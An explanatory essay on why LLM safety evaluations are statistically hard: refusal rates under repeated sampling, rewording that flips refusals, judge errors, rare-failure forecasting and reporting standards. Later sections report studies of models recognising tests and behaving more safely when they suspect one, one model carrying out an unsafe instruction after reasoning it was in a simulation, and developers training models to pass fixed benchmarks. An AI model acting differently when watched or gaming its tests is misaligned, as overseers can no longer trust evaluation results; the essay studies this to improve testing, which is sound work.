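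The researchers ran 25,000 inputs through the filter, 7,453 of which reached the classifier. They then switched the classifier off and counted how many final decisions changed. The answer depended on what happened to the inputs it would have judged:

| What the researchers did to the classifier | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Switched it off and treated its inputs as allowed | 674 |
| Switched it off and left its inputs unresolved | 135 |
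| Switched it off and used the filter's own fallback | 12 |
| Made it always answer "malicious" | 12 |
| Made it always answer "benign" | 140 |

Replacing the classifier's answers with a constant left the rest of the filter intact. The two constants together changed 152 decisions, and no other set of answers could have changed more. The filter blocked nearly all the borderline inputs whatever the classifier answered. Most of the 674 changes therefore came from the new route those inputs took, and switching to a much stronger classifier made little difference.

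A similar distinction applies to prompts, although they have no such route. Deleting instruction 4 shows what the model does by default when the shop's prompt doesn't mention order numbers, which may be to ask for the number anyway. Replacing the instruction with "Don't ask for the order number" tests whether its content matters. Replacing it with an unrelated sentence of the same length removes the instruction but keeps the prompt's length and layout about the same. The results of these three tests can differ without any of them being wrong.

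Replacement also produces normal questions, such as "How do I terminate a python process running in the background?", instead of the broken sentences that delta debugging creates, such as "I kill a". DDOR's rewriting step is therefore better evidence of what caused the original refusal than the deletions that precede it.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could try both possible constants for the filter, but no one can list every alternative to an instruction. A model might answer a prompt that says "stop" and refuse the same prompt with "terminate", so the shop should try several replacements before drawing a conclusion.

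### Checking the diagnosis on fresh runs

When many instructions are tested, one can appear to cause a failure by chance, just as a large test suite can produce false alarms. The instruction with the largest measured effect probably has a smaller true effect, because chance is likely to have inflated the measurement.

The shop should therefore use the search only to choose which instruction to test. It can then compare the original prompt with a version that changes only that instruction, using new runs on customer messages that weren't used in the search. If refund promises fall from 30% to 10% again, the diagnosis is probably right. The shop also needs to rerun its whole test suite, because the change may have broken something else.

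Sometimes deleting each instruction in turn makes no difference. The prompt may contain redundant instructions or leave something out, or the model itself may be at fault. The chatbot that failed to tell a customer to unplug a dangerous lamp had no faulty instruction to delete.

Ordinary fault localisation has the same difficulty with missing code. When the correct fix is a new line, Kapugama counts the line just after the gap as the right answer, which takes the programmer to the right place. But in a prompt, the missing instruction could go almost anywhere. The shop has to guess what it is, add "Tell customers to stop using a dangerous product", and check whether the failures become less common.

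## What do these limits mean for safety evaluations?

The shop can tolerate a few bad replies if it knows roughly how many to expect. Some failures are too serious for that, such as a model telling a stranger how to make a poison gas. Safety evaluations look for these failures, often by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. They have all the difficulties of the shop's tests, and in addition, a failure too rare to show up in testing can still happen every day once millions of people use the model.

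### What a clean result proves

Suppose a laboratory sends a model 300 harmful requests and gets 300 refusals. If the model fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n
```

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The laboratory can't conclude that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 runs about 74% of the time. In a million uses, the same model would fail about 1,000 times. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and lowering it to 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

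As with the shop's messages, repeating requests is a poor substitute for testing new ones. If some requests always fail and the rest never do, running each of the 300 requests ten times leaves the bound for requests in general at 1%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent requests would give. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also warns that repeated replies can be correlated for other reasons, such as temporary server conditions, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

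Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of uses to predict the number of failures in deployment. The prediction depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In 9,000 runs per model at temperature zero, GPT-OSS-20B produced gibberish 6.1% of the time. Gemma 3N almost never did, but it failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. Counting gibberish as a safety failure makes the two models look much more alike.

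### Asking the same question again

Someone who wants a harmful answer can resend a refused request, and one success is enough. By the pass@k formula, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gives these chances:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests to five small open models, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. An LLM judge graded the replies.

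| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one run | Requests with at least one, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

After a single run, the last four models would seem about equally safe. The models' safety ranking can also change with the number of runs. The larger Llama model gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 runs per request.

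A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated runs. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000, a safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 runs each. If the judge raises false alarms equally often on every model, they can't explain most of the result for Llama-3.1-8B, because the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo. But false alarms may have increased all five failure rates.

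*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers ran 50 harmful requests 100 times each, unchanged. A program that looked for refusal phrases found at least one reply that appeared to comply for every request, and two other automatic methods found one for 80% and 50% of requests. When the researchers inspected the replies themselves, the figure was about 42%, which is still a high failure rate when no special attack was used.

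As with the shop's two messages of unequal difficulty, an average failure rate isn't enough to predict the outcome of repeated attempts. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate how the rates vary between requests before predicting the outcome of many attempts. They also devote more of their runs to requests where success is rarer.

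### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way to measure rare failures, called importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces harmful replies much more often, then correct for the alteration:

```
estimated failure rate = average over the copy's replies of
  (1 if harmful, 0 if not) × (reply's probability under the real model
                              / reply's probability under the copy)
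```

Suppose half of the copy's 500 replies are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the real model. The estimated failure rate is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who ran the real model 500 times would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against the 10,000 ordinary runs. The two generally agreed, and the estimates took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. The 10,000 runs were also too few to check the smallest estimates, some of which were below one in a million.

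A related problem is that a small test may not include the requests that cause the most trouble. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a dangerous output for each request in a test set, then look at how the ten highest probabilities grow with the number of requests. Plotted on a suitable scale, these lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

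Tests on Claude models used 900 requests to predict how likely the worst of 90,000 was to produce harmful output. Of the misuse forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding whether to investigate further, but with a forecast of 1 in 1,000, the true value could easily be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Across all set sizes, forecasts for the worst request were too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information.

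### A user who searches for a failure

Both the 3/n bound and these forecasts apply to requests similar to the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study users who adapt their requests to the model's replies.

Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 makes a model give a dangerous answer every time. A test of 300 random phrasings has a 97% chance of missing it. An ordinary user is unlikely to find it either, but a determined one can keep trying variations and build on the ones that almost work. Once that user finds the phrasing and shares it, anyone who uses it will get the dangerous answer every time, even though the failure rate across random phrasings is only 0.01%.

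Even a simple search can find wordings that make a harmful reply much more likely. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. This example is extreme, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common enough that the researchers consider a single estimate a poor guide to how a model will behave in use.

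Evaluators therefore also need people or programs that actively look for failures. If these find none, evaluators still can't put a simple bound like 3/n on the failure rate, because the next attacker may use a method that nobody tried.

### How often does a refusal flip?

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each request five times at each of four temperatures. An LLM judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. At temperature 0, 4.9% to 12.0% of requests got more than one label across the five runs, depending on the model. At temperature 1, 12.6% to 23.6% did. Larsen's headline figure of 18% to 28% combines all four temperatures, so it overstates the inconsistency a tester with fixed settings would see.

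Some of the flips came from the judge, which ran at a temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5 gave identical replies to 154 requests in all five runs at temperature zero, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 51 of the 81 flips that Larsen counted for this model. For Llama 3.1, only one of 643 sets of identical replies received mixed labels, so most of that model's flips were probably real.

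The flips were also concentrated in requests where the right answer is debatable. Larsen defines a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies get the same label. In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1, 89% of requests that seemed to concern copyright were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

Larsen recommends at least three runs per request, because the majority label from three runs matched the majority label from all 20 about 95% of the time. But the majority label is the wrong measure for a serious harm, because a model that refuses in 12 runs and gives full instructions in eight would count as refusing.

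*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports smaller changes. Across identical runs with greedy decoding, only 12% to 58% of replies repeated word for word, but the verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The overall refusal rate can therefore be fairly stable even when different requests fail in each run.

### Safe in one wording, unsafe in another

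Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, separated the effect of wording from run-to-run variation. They wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation, and ran them on five models at temperature zero. Repeating the original wording five times on two of the models produced no new failures for any of the 370 requests, although the text of the replies often changed. Larsen found more flips at the same temperature, but counted any change of label as a flip, including a move from refusal to partial help.

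Changing the wording made much more difference. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests got a safe response in their original form but an unsafe one in at least one of the other four forms. The average failure rate barely moved, though, and no form was consistently the most dangerous. Most of the six statistically significant changes made the model safer. Hua and colleagues' benchmark results also showed a stable average despite changes in individual answers.

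Wording also affected harmless requests. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of them got an answer in their original form but a refusal in another. DDOR tries to repair these wrongful refusals. A safety report should count them too, since otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

Refusals are fairly easy to judge. In 2026, a small group of researchers spent five days studying behaviours that are harder to judge: whether models are honest, try to persuade people of harmful claims, or flatter users. They tested 14 models on two or three base prompts per behaviour. They ran each base prompt 20 times and each of 26 variations, such as a typing error or a change of tone, four times.

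On the flattery test, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's scores more than repeating it did. The same was true of most models on the other two tests, though less clearly. Few changes in wording consistently raised or lowered scores. The main exception was presenting a question as hypothetical, which made models more sycophantic, especially the weaker ones. The researchers had expected larger models to be more stable and deeper changes in wording to have larger effects, but found no clear support for either idea.

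With only four runs, large apparent effects can easily be chance. If a model is honest half the time, the share of honest replies in four runs has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The results also can't show how often rewording matters in general, because they cover only two or three base prompts. The researchers didn't measure whether rewording changed the ranking of the models, which many readers of a safety comparison want to know.

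### Testing what developers claim

Developers publish long safety reports, often called system cards, with their models. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* presents LEST, a tool that turns the claims in these reports into tests. The researchers collected 56 safety claims about self-harm, violent content and bias from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Only 29 of the claims could be tested by sending prompts to the model. Most of the others concerned its internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders couldn't repeat. The researchers then searched 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, an existing safety benchmark, and found at least one relevant prompt for 17 of the 29 claims. A benchmark can therefore include a category on violent content without testing a developer's claims about it.

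A claim also determines what counts as a failure. If a system card reports that a model will occasionally comply with extreme requests, a harmful reply is consistent with that claim. The researchers judged a refusal test suitable for 11 claims, nine of which had matching prompts.

Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 original requests and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers then made 1,836 altered versions by changing single words, rephrasing sentences or naming a different group of people. Three automatic judges voted on each reply and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but complied with an altered one. The researchers checked all 312 by hand and confirmed 19.

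Many of the false alarms came from alterations that had made the prompts harmless. In a sample of 150 altered prompts, 89% kept the original harmful intent, but only 28% of the 312 flagged cases clearly did. The models correctly answered many of the harmless requests, and those answers were flagged as failures, so faulty tests were concentrated among the flagged cases. A spot check of the whole set would have missed this problem.

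The 19 confirmed failures amount to about 0.6% of the altered prompts whose originals the models had refused. They involved 11 of 167 model-request pairs and contradicted six of the nine claims. The altered prompts thus revealed more than the original 97 requests, which alone suggested that both models refused almost everything. But a single counterexample disproves only an absolute claim, such as "the model never does this", and testing a claim about a rate requires estimating that rate.

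It's also unclear how many of the 19 were due to the new wording. When the researchers reran the flagged prompts four times each, the judges labelled about one reply in five as a refusal. The researchers didn't rerun the original requests, some of which might have produced a harmful reply on a second attempt.

### When the model recognises the test

A language model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. Ordinary software, such as a leap-year function, behaves differently under test only if an engineer writes code to make it do so, as happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars during emissions checks.

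*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of records from safety and capability tests and records of real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test record as more test-like 89% of the time, and the weakest models would do so 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

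Models can recognise tests when asked, but this does not show that they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. Evidence on behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert behaviour, while adding such reasoning reduced it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results, but also a study of open models that found at most a small effect on answers.

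*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. It may have been more careful because it suspected a test, or because the tasks that looked most like tests also had more obvious dangers. In one case, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation where refusing might be the right answer, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

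Evaluators usually read a model's reasoning to detect whether it suspects it is being tested, but this can miss a lot. Donnelly and colleagues describe a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When researchers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned on its own that it might be being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A laboratory that tracked only these spontaneous mentions would have thought the newer model recognised fewer tests.

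Donnelly and colleagues also tried to detect test recognition from a model's internal activity. They trained a Qwen model to add a special symbol to its answer when it classified a prompt as a test, but not to mention testing in its reasoning. The symbol marked the replies to detect. They tried three kinds of detection method, and none could reliably identify those replies from internal activity before the symbol appeared.

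If a model behaves better when it is being tested, more runs won't correct the error. The 3/n bound would apply only to its failure rate in tests, which could be much lower than its failure rate in use. Realistic test requests reduce this risk, and a laboratory can also compare its test results with a sample of real conversations.

### When a suite stops being a fair test

If a developer trains a model on the requests in a safety benchmark, the model may learn to refuse those requests without learning to refuse similar ones. Similarly, a programmer could make a leap-year function pass its test for 1900 by adding a line that returns False for that year alone. A colleague who read the code would notice that line, but nobody can find its equivalent by reading a model's billions of parameters.

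A model can also learn about a test indirectly, because papers and discussions about a benchmark can end up in training data as easily as the benchmark itself. Donnelly and colleagues cite work suggesting that models that have learned how evaluations are designed may score as safer, even when they don't mention a test in their reasoning.

A test suite can become less useful even if no model is trained on it. Suppose the shop tries 20 versions of its prompt on the same 100 messages and keeps the one with the highest score. If all 20 have a true pass rate of 90%, the winner will score about 95% on average, because the shop has picked the luckiest result. On 100 new messages, its score will drop back to about 90%. The same thing happens when a laboratory adjusts a model until it passes a fixed set of safety tests. To prevent this, testers can keep some requests hidden until the final check and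 replace any that have influenced a decision.

Fixed suites are still useful for catching known failures that return. Once a laboratory has found a request that makes its model fail, it can rerun that request on every new version with little effort. If an update brings the failure back in half of all runs, five runs have a 97% chance of catching it. The suite doesn't need to represent all users for this purpose, and a failure on it is informative even if the model has seen the suite before.

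Suites also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a published test and dispute the result, as the LEST researchers did for six claims. A statement such as "we tested the model extensively" can't be checked this way. But a suite can't detect a problem that its authors wrote no test for, as OpenAI learned from GPT-4o's sycophancy. The smaller suites in Kahani and Bagherzadeh's study often missed lifted bans for a similar reason.

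### What a safety report should state

"The model refused 99.8% of harmful requests" is hard to interpret without knowing how the tester got the number. A report on an imaginary test of 300 requests could include the following:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact prompts | The system prompt and the full text of 250 requests, with 50 held back for an outside evaluator |
| Model version | The dated version of the model and the dates of the test |
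| Settings | Temperature 1, replies of up to 2,000 tokens, no fixed seed |
| Runs per input | Ten runs of each request in each wording; in the original wording, 7 of 3,000 replies were harmful, from 4 requests |
| Judge error | The judge flagged 37 of those 3,000 replies, and people confirmed 7; it missed 6 of 100 known harmful replies |
| Spread across wordings | Five wordings of each request; failure rates from 0.1% to 0.6%; 9 requests failed in at least one wording |

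A safety evaluation report should state how many requests led to failures as well as the overall failure rate, because seven harmful replies to one request are a different problem from one harmful reply to each of seven requests. The report also needs to define a failure and explain how the tester chose the requests, since any bound on the failure rate applies only to requests chosen in the same way.

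Besides the temperature, Larsen lists the GPU type, batch size, software versions and the judge's own temperature as settings. The judge's temperature helps to explain why identical replies got different labels. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewriting the judge's instructions also changed the harmful rate for one model, DeepSeek V3, from 13.3% to 37.5%.

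Running one wording repeatedly doesn't show how much results vary between wordings, so Zhou, Yao and colleagues argue that a safety score should include that uncertainty separately. Li and colleagues recommend also reporting a measure of how easily models can recognise each benchmark as a test.

Publishing every prompt makes a result easier to check, but it also makes it easier to train the next model on the test. Some prompts may also be dangerous to publish. A laboratory can release most of its prompts and give the rest to an independent evaluator, who can rerun them and report whether the failure rate is similar.
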